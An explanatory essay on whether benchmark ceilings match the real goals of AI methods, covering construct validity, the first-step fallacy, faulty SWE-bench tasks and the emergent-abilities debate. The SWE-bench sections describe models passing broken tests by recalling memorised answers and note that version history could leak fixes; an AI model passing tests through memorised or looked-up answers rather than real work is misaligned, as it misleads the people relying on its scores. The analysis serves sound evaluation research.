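# Does the top of a performance metric correspond to the real goal of an AI method?

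## What is a metric's ceiling, and when does it match the goal?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly report progress as numbers. For example, a new language model answers 92% of a test's questions correctly, up from its predecessor's 85%, or a game program gains fifty rating points. People who read these numbers usually want to know whether the method is on its way to doing the job its builders have in mind. Whether a steady climb towards the top of the scale is a good sign of that depends on what the top represents.

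A driving theory test illustrates the terms used here. The licensing authority's *goal*, the ability or result it is really after, is safe driving. It cannot follow every candidate for ten years and count the accidents, so it sets a paper of fifty questions. The *metric* is the rule that turns a candidate's paper into a mark, here one point per right answer. The questions and the marking rule, the same for everyone, together form a *benchmark*. The mark is a *proxy* for safe driving because the authority uses it in place of accident records. The *ceiling* is the best value the metric can take, here fifty. (For a metric that counts mistakes, the best value is the lowest one and is usually called the "floor".) *Construct validity* is the degree to which the paper measures what the authority says it measures. It would be poor if candidates could get full marks by memorising the answers without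 ever sitting in a car.

An AI benchmark uses a task and a metric to measure an ability. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. The benchmark assumes that a model whose answers match the key is reasoning, and that assumption needs support.

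### Four relations between ceiling and goal

How a metric's ceiling relates to the goal depends on whether a system at the ceiling would have reached the goal, and whether a system that had reached the goal would score at the ceiling. Each can be true or false, so there are four cases.

If both answers are yes, the ceiling is the goal. For example, a team might want its program to beat the world chess champion, and count the games the program wins against the champion. If the program wins every game, the team has fully achieved its goal.

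A metric's ceiling falls short of the goal when a system much weaker than a fully able one would also get full marks. This happens with a translation test made up of easy sentences. It also happens with a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, because examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so full marks are little evidence that a student can solve problems with large numbers.

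The ceiling can also lie beyond the goal. To predict every next word of someone else's text, a system would have to match the writer's choice even where several words were equally good. No human author could do that, and ordinary writing jobs don't require it. A system may therefore do everything its builders wanted while its predictions are still far from perfect.

In the remaining case both answers are no, and the ceiling lies to one side. Suppose the metric rewards a system for reproducing one particular human translation. A better translation in different words loses marks, while a perfect copy repeats the translator's slips. (BLEU, a common score based on word sequences shared with human reference translations, is a relative of this metric.)

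Whether a metric's ceiling matches the goal depends on the stated goal, so the same metric can match one goal and not another. Some builders of chess programs only wanted to win at chess, while others saw winning as a route to general intelligence. For the second group, the ceiling fell far short of the goal because, according to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), neither the programs nor the knowledge that went into them carried over to anything except similar board games.

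Now take an invented series of scores. Five successive versions of a system get 50, 75, 88, 94 and 97 out of 100. Each version halves the distance that the last one left to the ceiling, so version *n* scores 100 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ), here rounded. Four quite different projects could have produced this curve:

- A chess program wins that percentage of its games against the champion, and its builders want it to win them all.
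- A translation program gets that percentage of easy sentences right. Easy sentences make up 80% of the real work, and the program fails on all the others.
- A program predicts that percentage of the next words in an office's form letters. The clerks need only 80% to do their work with it.
- A translation program's output overlaps to that degree with one reference translation. Up to the third version it is learning the language; after that it learns only the reference translator's favourite turns of phrase.

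The table gives the score and, for each project, an invented figure out of 100 for how much of the goal the system has achieved.

| Version | Score | Chess (ceiling is the goal) | Easy sentences (falls short) | Form letters (lies beyond) | One reference (to one side) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 63 | 45 |
| 2 | 75 | 75 | 60 | 94 | 65 |
| 3 | 88 | 88 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| 4 | 94 | 94 | 75 | 100 | 70 |
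| 5 | 97 | 97 | 78 | 100 | 70 |

The easy-sentence program will never get past 80, and the one-reference program stopped improving two versions ago. The form-letter program was finished by version 3, and any money its builders spent afterwards bought nothing they needed. Yet the scores are identical in all four projects, so no curve-fitting can tell them apart. The curve is equally likely under each of the four relations, so seeing it doesn't change the odds between them. It does show that the method is improving at whatever the metric measures. Learning more requires another kind of evidence, such as results on the hard sentences or readers' opinions of the translations.

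Construct validity requires evidence of that kind, but benchmark papers often don't provide it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, even counting those that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. About a third compared the scores with a human baseline, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Where the articles defined the ability being tested, almost half of the definitions were contested, which makes it hard to say even in principle what a full score would mean.

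Psychologists faced this problem much earlier because they cannot observe reasoning or personality directly. One of their solutions is to state how an ability should relate to other abilities, then check whether the measurements correlate that way. For instance, higher marks on the driving theory test should go with fewer accidents and should not depend much on handwriting. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends this method for language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis, takes a statistical approach and estimates a few underlying capabilities from many benchmark results. Those estimates predicted results on unfamiliar kinds of benchmark better than models based on scaling laws, which forecast performance from a language model's size. This is a meaningful check,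 but only against other benchmark scores.

People can mistake a benchmark's name for evidence that a high-scoring system has the ability it names. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) pointed to tests with names such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When machines outscored the human participants, news outlets ran headlines claiming that computers were getting better than people at reading. But the tests covered only narrow versions of the skills in their titles, and systems could score well on many of them by using statistical shortcuts.

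### Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and the first step

The worry is older than any benchmark now in use. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first full-time workers in machine translation, estimated that the field grew during the 1950s from almost nothing to some 200 to 250 full-time workers. After touring the American research groups, he advised the US Office of Naval Research in *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1959) that fully automatic, high-quality translation was an unreasonable aim. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) explains why so many people had thought otherwise. Early programs solved many problems quickly, and an expert reader could often make good use of the output. But "the problems solved until then were indeed many but just the simplest ones", Bar-Hillel wrote, and the "few" that remained were "very hard indeed".

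Bar-Hillel's appendix *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) uses arithmetic to show how a count can mislead. A Russian sentence of twenty words, twelve or thirteen of them ambiguous, may have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that settles all but four words, and leaves three options for each of those, cuts the number to 81. That eliminates more than 99% of the renderings but leaves about a third of the ambiguous words unresolved, and Bar-Hillel thought that the methods of the day could not safely get even that far. Borrowing a phrase from earlier writers on translation, he called it the "80% fallacy" to assume that the remainder would take only a small extra effort. The last 20% would take many times as much effort as the first 80%, and a few per cent would never be achievable.

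The appendix also gives a hard case, in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the text then says "The box was in the pen." A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel held that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out. When colleagues suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked, Bar-Hillel replied that this would take a universal encyclopedia and called the idea "utterly chimerical". Within months, Masterman (1959) objected in *Fictitious Sentences in Language* that English speakers do not understand the sentence anyway.

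The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended the complaint to AI as a whole in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He quoted Bar-Hillel's passage on the simplest problems and found the same pattern of dramatic early success followed by diminishing returns in game playing and problem solving. Two AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim "tangible progress" toward reaching the moon. The climber does get a few metres nearer to the moon, and his score on a metric of height above the ground would improve steadily until he reached the top of the tree.

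Dreyfus then asked whether the field was on a continuum, like a body approaching the speed of light, where each further gain takes more effort than the last, or faced a discontinuity, like the man in the tree, for whom no amount of further climbing will help. Diminishing returns look much the same in both cases.

This mistake is now known as the first-step fallacy. In a later definition that Mitchell quotes, Dreyfus described it as the belief that AI has been inching along a continuum since the earliest programs, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". He credited the tree-climbing comparison to his brother Stuart, an engineer. Dreyfus and Mitchell both attribute the term to Bar-Hillel, but the 1960 appendix speaks of the 80% fallacy, which is a slightly different error. The 80% fallacy is misjudging how much effort the remaining progress will take,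 while the first-step fallacy is believing that the current approach leads to the goal when it doesn't.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), answered Dreyfus in a long and often insulting memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Much of it concerns the details of chess and checkers, but several of its arguments apply to any attempt to predict the future from past scores. Papert objected that Dreyfus treated the failure of one algorithm as proof that the problem had no solution, and never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. He also objected that Dreyfus claimed AI had stagnated without supplying a measure of progress.

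That last objection is serious because Dreyfus had taken the supposed stagnation as a sign that "the boundary is near". This is the first-step inference in reverse, and if a rising curve can't show that the goal lies ahead, a flat curve can't rule that out.

Papert also thought a first step could be valuable in ways its performance didn't show. The Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk lasted only twelve seconds, but part of their achievement was to give up on an aircraft that was stable by itself and build one that a pilot could control. People watching the flight could not see that. Papert saw something similar in Richard Greenblatt's chess program, which was unusually easy for its programmers to understand and modify. On this view, a first attempt's score may be the least informative thing about it, and researchers can reasonably treat a limited success as a hint about where to go next.

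Papert's favourite evidence also came from Greenblatt's program. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged a game between Dreyfus and the program, and the program won.

Later events proved the pessimists wrong on both disputed tasks. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, using digital hardware of the general kind that Dreyfus had thought inadequate. Machine translation is now an everyday tool, and current language models easily interpret the box in the pen correctly. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were right that early success was poor evidence of final success, but a fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion, and they were wrong to conclude that computers would not eventually succeed.

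Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024) sort seventy years of work on machine translation into rule-based, statistical, example-based and language-model systems. The field reached good translation largely by replacing the dictionary programs of the 1950s, rather than by adding rules to them until they could handle every hard sentence. Bar-Hillel partly anticipated this. In his 1960 survey, he warned against overestimating statistics, but he also wrote that only machines able to learn could ever translate well consistently. A smooth performance curve for the dictionary programs would have tracked a method that later systems largely replaced.

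## Is a perfect score possible when some test items are faulty?

The examples so far assumed that the marking is right. Suppose instead that the answer key to the driving theory test is wrong on two of its fifty questions. A candidate who knows every rule of the road and answers accordingly will lose both marks, and so scores 48 at best. A candidate who gets 50 must have given two wrong answers that match the key, by luck or by having seen the key.

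The *reachable ceiling* is the best score that correct work can earn after allowing for faulty items. If a share *b* of the items reject correct work, the reachable ceiling is 1 − *b*. The full sum for any system is

score = (1 − *b*) × *c* + *b* × *g*

where *c* is the share of sound items that the system gets right, and *g* is the share of faulty items that it passes in spite of the fault. Correct work gives at most *c* = 1 and *g* = 0. A score above 1 − *b* means that *g* is greater than zero, and ability at the task doesn't explain that by itself.

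Image recognition had this problem before coding agents existed. The validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 50,000 pictures with one label each, and a program scores by producing that label. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 6% of those labels were wrong, so a program that labelled every picture correctly would score about 94% at most. The average error rate across ten popular test sets was at least 3.3%. They also found that programs can score above such a limit by learning and repeating habitual mistakes, which training and test labels often share. Large networks did this more than small ones.

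### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Faults are harder to spot in coding benchmarks, where hidden tests take the place of an answer key. SWE-bench (2023) takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a reported problem that the project's developers have since fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The grading software then runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second passes both before and after the developers' fix, and is used to check whether the model's change broke anything else. The model earns the point only if every test passes.

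Most of these tests were written by the developers who made the original repair, and they only needed to check that repair. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a different repair can solve the reported problem and still fail the tests. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove tasks with this problem. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this set became standard in announcements of new models.

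By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The slowdown could have reflected the limits of the models or faults in the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the tests. The auditors took the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

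The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In about 49 of them, the tests require details of the original repair that the description doesn't specify. One such task is to make a diagram tool show Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately. In about 26 more tasks, the tests check for work that the description doesn't ask for. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three problems at once, and the benchmark describes only one of them but tests for all three. The other seven tasks had assorted faults.

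Eighty-two tasks are 16.4% of 500, so correct work could earn at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, about 19 points below a perfect score but less than three points below that maximum. On this reading, scores were leveling off because the models were already passing nearly all the tasks they could fairly pass.

The sum rests first on the assumption that the 362 tasks outside the audit are sound. This is reasonable with respect to overly strict tests, because o3 solved those tasks consistently, which would be unlikely if the tests rejected correct work. The 59.4% should not be applied to the whole benchmark, because the auditors picked tasks that a model tended to fail, and faulty tasks are more common among those. Applying it to every task would give a ceiling of 41%, about half of what models were already scoring. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and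 colleagues, 2026) reports each error rate in its survey with the sample it came from, partly because auditors may inspect samples with many suspicious cases.

The calculation also assumes that correct work always fails on a faulty task. OpenAI described the 82 tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", a slightly weaker claim. If a test accepts only one of two equally sensible return values, about half of correct solutions will pass it. More generally, if a share *p* of correct work passes the faulty tasks, correct work scores 1 − *b*(1 − *p*) on average. With *p* at one half, the average rises from 83.6% to 91.8%.

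Finally, the sum relies on the engineers' judgement, and other estimates differ. The research group Epoch AI, which runs its own version of the benchmark and now labels it "flawed", earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10% (*SWE-bench Verified*). Aggarwal and Hu flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%, as having overly strict tests. They had two language models read each task's description and tests and judge whether every reasonable correct solution would pass, and they flagged a task only if both models answered no. On tasks that earlier evidence had sorted, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

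### Scores above the reachable ceiling

Later models scored well above 83.6%. Anthropic reported 93.9% for its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after the audit, and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from an independent tester, listed 16 models above 83.6% by September 1. Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, or 485 of the 500 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 tasks outside the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty, it must also have passed at least 67 of those 82. The table shows the same calculation for the other two estimates.

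| Estimate | Faulty tasks | Reachable ceiling | Faulty tasks that a 97% score must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (earlier) | 25 to 50 | 90–95% | at least 10 to 35 |
| OpenAI | 82 | 83.6% | at least 67 |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 117 | 76.6% | at least 102 |

All three estimates leave something unexplained. According to Aggarwal and Hu, a model can pass a test that checks unstated details by guessing them, inferring them from the surrounding code, or recalling them from its training.

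Inference is the most innocent of these. Aggarwal and Hu flag a task when some reasonable solution would fail, so other solutions to a flagged task can still pass. Their method flagged four tasks that human reviewers had cleared and that nearly every leading system solved. The tests required details such as a particular list order or the exact wording of an error message, and the systems evidently tended to make the same choices as the original developers. An employer would value some of this, since programmers are supposed to follow a project's conventions.

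It didn't help earlier systems much, however. The top 30 entries on the public leaderboard that Aggarwal and Hu examined solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. To test whether strict tests caused this gap, they had a language model loosen the disputed requirements, then reran 2,186 failed attempts at the flagged tasks. This time 61% passed, enough to add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each entry's total. Loosening a test also lets bad work pass, so they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of failed attempts at those tasks passed. They therefore treat the gains as upper limits, but the gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that strict tests had lowered scores.

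Recall is more troubling. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Contamination is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because developers train models on public code, and the projects, their repairs and their release notes are public. OpenAI first noticed it when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that need a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included statements that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

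OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely, in GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 the description, original repair and tests for each task, and had it question the three models over fifteen turns to find out what they had memorized. Another model graded how much new detail they produced, and a second check ruled out cases in which GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the altered line of code and its line numbers from little more than a task's identifier.

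This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores. The questioning was designed to draw out memorized material that a model might never use when working on a task normally.

Anthropic tried to estimate how much memorisation affected Claude Mythos Preview's scores. An automated auditor compared every solution with the original repair and estimated the probability that the model had memorised the repair, based on signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the compared models appeared to have memorised the repair, and scored the models again. At its reference setting, which removed 8–15% of the tasks in each SWE-bench version, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the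 improvement, and added that the model had also improved on internal benchmarks that were not in any training data.

That is decent evidence that the newer model was a better programmer than the older one, but weaker evidence about what a score of 93.9% means. Such an auditor would find little sign of memorisation if a model remembered a single parameter name and wrote everything else itself, yet that name can determine whether a correct solution passes. Anthropic's results may show this effect. As it put the suspicious tasks back, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed roughly level, which Anthropic called consistent with the new model having memorised some of the harder ones.

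A cruder way to exceed the ceiling is to look up the answer during the test. A project's version history contains the later repair, so a model with access to the full history could read it. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes all history after the original problem report and cuts off network access.

OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and stopped reporting the score. The later results don't settle whether that was right. Models became much better at programming during 2026, and a better programmer is also better at inferring what a project's developers would have done. Excellent inference, good memory, or a mixture of the two could explain a score of 97%. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to supply the unstated details from the description alone, then again with the code, and comparing models by release date.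 If a model can supply the details only when it has the code, that is evidence of inference. If it produces an arbitrary name without the code, that is evidence of memory.

### SWE-bench Pro and errors in both directions

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark with longer, more realistic tasks. Contamination seemed rarer there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. Leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

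OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, then examined the replacement benchmark in the same way. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which were reviewed in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. It found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

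Repeating the earlier calculation gives a highest reachable score of about 70%, yet the best models had already scored 80.3%. The calculation is wrong mainly because it counts two kinds of fault with opposite effects as "broken". Some tasks have overly strict tests, or descriptions that omit or contradict what the tests require, so correct work fails. Others have tests that check too little of what the description asks for, so incomplete work passes. These lax tests don't lower the highest reachable score, because correct work passes them too.

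Lax tests were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents' review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers'. Excluding those tasks from the faulty total leaves about 170 or 180 whose tests reject correct work, which raises the reachable ceiling to about 77% or 75%. A score of 80.3% is still higher, by 26 or 36 tasks. Lax tests therefore explain part of the gap, and guessing, inference or recall must account for the rest, unless some of the faulty tasks are easier to pass than the reviewers thought.

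The score also doesn't show how well a model does on the sound tasks. With 30% of tasks broken, a model at 80.3% could have solved anywhere from 72% of the sound tasks, if it passed every broken one, to all of them, if it passed about a third of the broken ones. Two models with the same score could differ by that much. Still, at least 27 of the 57 points gained over the eight months must have come from sound tasks, because broken tasks can account for at most 30.

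SWE-bench Verified also has lax tests, which OpenAI's count of 82 leaves out. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the benchmark's tasks by targeting code that the original tests never exercised and by writing plausible but wrong solutions for the new tests to catch. About one in five previously passing solutions from the 30 leading systems then failed, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of that drop may be undeserved because, as Wu and colleagues note, extra tests can also reject valid alternatives. Still, the original tests failed some correct solutions and passed some incorrect ones, and the net effect could not be determined from the score.

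An outsider could avoid much of this problem by scoring models only on the sound tasks. But Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its overall findings without saying which tasks had failed either audit. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail, including a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. According to Aggarwal and Hu, another team collected 119 publicly reported problem tasks in SWE-bench Pro and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow.

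Scores on the unrepaired version have kept rising. In November 2026 Morph, a vendor of coding tools, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9% in a collection of developers' self-reported results. By the counts above, a model with that score must have passed more than half of the tasks that reject correct work. On Scale AI's leaderboard, which runs every model with the same supporting software, the best score was 61.5%, from a different model. That score does not exceed any of these ceilings.

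OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro five months after making it. It attributed the problems to the source of the tasks. Developers write problem reports and tests for one another, often during a long discussion, and don't intend them to serve as a self-contained exam. OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models.

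## When does progress look smooth or sudden only because of the scale?

Even if every item on a test is sound and every mark is correct, researchers still have to choose the units for reporting the result, and that choice affects how fast progress looks and how near the top seems. For example, a program that improves from 50% of answers right to 59% and one that improves from 90% to 99% both gain 9 percentage points, but the first makes 18% fewer errors than before and the second makes 90% fewer.

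| Unit | From 50% to 59% | From 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers per hundred | up by 9 | up by 9 |
| Wrong answers per hundred | 50 to 41 | 10 to 1 |
| Answers per mistake, on average | 2 to 2.4 | 10 to 100 |
| Log-odds | up by 0.36 | up by 2.40 |

The gains are equal in percentage points but differ greatly in error rate, since one program still makes about four-fifths of its old mistakes and the other makes a tenth of them. *Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the number of right answers for every wrong one, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They rise from 0 to 0.36 for the first program and from 2.20 to 4.60 for the second, so the gain near the top is more than six times as large by this measure.

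A system that leads on one of these scales leads on all of them, but the spacing between systems and the position of the top differ. A score of 99% is one percentage point short of perfect, but the log-odds scale has no top, because a perfect score is infinite on it.

The right unit depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a clerk checks every answer and corrects the wrong ones, each program's improvement saves nine corrections per hundred answers, so percentage points are a fair measure. If the program works unattended and one mistake ruins the job, the number of answers per mistake matters more, and the program that reached 99% has improved much more.

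The invented series 50, 75, 88, 94, 97, in which each version halves the distance to the ceiling, also looks different depending on the scale. In percentage points, the gains shrink from 25 to 3, so progress seems to slow. On a logarithmic chart of the errors, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the five versions lie on a straight line.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether language models gain some abilities suddenly or only seem to. A model's size is its number of *parameters*, the values that training adjusts. As models grow, their *prediction loss*, a measure of how badly they predict the *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in unseen text, falls smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) drew attention to abilities that seemed to break this pattern. They called an ability *emergent*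 if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

Arithmetic was one of their examples. OpenAI built GPT-3, its 2020 language model, in several sizes. On a test of short additions, subtractions and multiplications, versions with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply from that size up. For three-digit addition, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

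If such jumps are real, a score near the bottom of a scale is a poor guide to what the next model will do. Wei and colleagues thought this might apply to harmful behaviour as well as useful skills. They also asked whether their metrics had caused the jumps. They wrote that marking a long answer right only if every character matches may "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They judged this an incomplete explanation at best, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require long answers.

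### From a smooth loss to a jump in accuracy

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric explained far more than that. Their argument starts from the prediction loss. For each token, a model gives a probability to every possible continuation, and its loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Suppose that the loss *ℓ* follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*, so that each doubling of *N* divides the loss by the same factor:

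*ℓ* = (*c*/*N*)ᵃ

where *c* and *a* are positive constants. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability *p* that the model gets a single token right:

*p* = exp(−*ℓ*)

As the loss falls towards zero, *p* rises smoothly towards 1. (On open-ended text the loss has a floor above zero, but a sum has only one right answer.) Now suppose that the answer is *L* tokens long, and that the metric gives a point only if all of them are right. If the model's mistakes on different tokens are independent, then

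accuracy ≈ *p*ᴸ = exp(−*Lℓ*)

Loss adds up over the tokens in an answer, so a model needs a per-token loss ten times lower to reach the same accuracy on a hundred-token answer as on a ten-token answer.

*Token edit distance* is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its average is roughly *L*(1 − *p*), so it falls linearly as *p* rises. The table gives both metrics.

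| Success per token (*p*) | 10 tokens: fully right | 10 tokens: average wrong | 100 tokens: fully right | 100 tokens: average wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 | 0.003% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 | 37% | 1 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

If an answer is 100 tokens long, a model that gets 90% of tokens right produces a perfect answer about once in 38,000 attempts. A model that gets 99% right does so more than a third of the time, though the average number of wrong tokens has only fallen from ten to one. Raising the per-token accuracy *p* by one percentage point always removes about one wrong token on average. The same rise increases exact-match accuracy by about 0.002 percentage points when *p* goes from 0.89 to 0.90, and by 63 percentage points when *p* goes from 0.99 to 1.

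The curve of *p*ᴸ is steep in places but has no break. It looks like a step when researchers test only a few models of widely spaced sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues could query four GPT-3 models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

They attribute the multiple-choice jumps to a threshold. A model earns the point for a question if it gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, a rise in that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the score for the question from 0 to 1. If many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size, the total score jumps. For the same rise, the *Brier score*, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

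Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, and they don't insist on the power law either. They use the model to show that a smooth improvement is enough to produce a sharp curve. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happened in the published cases.

### Three tests of the explanation

In their most direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same outputs in two ways. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose abruptly with model size, while token edit distance improved steadily. They also generated many more test questions, because low accuracy can look like zero on a small test. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts has about a 90% chance of getting every answer wrong on a hundred-question test. On the larger tests, even the smallest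 model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with answer length at about the rate *p*ᴸ predicts.

Schaeffer and colleagues next surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. If abilities really appear suddenly, the jumps should show up under any reasonable metric. In a hand-made list of claimed emergent abilities, over 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice threshold. This percentage is meaningful because BIG-Bench often scores one task by several metrics, so jumps could also have appeared under the others. For tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice metric, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score.

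Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. One family of networks learned to compress and rebuild photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" to rebuild images suddenly appeared. They produced a similar jump with handwritten characters by giving a point only if a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show how easily a metric can create a jump, but they can't show that metrics created the jumps reported in language models.

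Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some claimed emergent abilities were probably products of the analysis. They explicitly said they were not claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

Berti and colleagues doubt that token edit distance is a good measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. The answers 2724 and 9725 each have one digit wrong, although the first is off by 7,000 and the second by 1. They also object that the charts from the larger tests use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. The objection is fair, but on a linear axis 0.1% looks the same as zero.

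They add that a few of the original jumps still appeared under metrics that give partial credit, including one in French-to-English translation, measured by BLEU. But in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU itself dropped sharply after a small rise in the error rate per token, which weakens that example.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of text and plotted their scores on 12 test sets against prediction loss instead of size. On eight of the test sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two collections of exam questions and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.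 Models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all followed the same curve.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability given to the right option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the questions. On a four-option exam, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model has learned which answer goes with which question. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided their Brier scores by the number of options, as Du and colleagues suspect, only the largest LaMDA model beat blind guessing on those tasks.

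These results show a threshold more than a jump. Scores stay flat until the loss falls to 2.2, then climb gradually as it falls further. Someone who saw only the flat part of the curve still couldn't have predicted where the climb would start. Du and colleagues didn't try continuous metrics on the math problems, so exact matching might explain the threshold there.

Part of the disagreement may come from training only one model of each size. Training begins from random parameter values and presents the data in a random order, both set by a number called the *seed*. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that couldn't. The probability of success rose gradually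 with model size.

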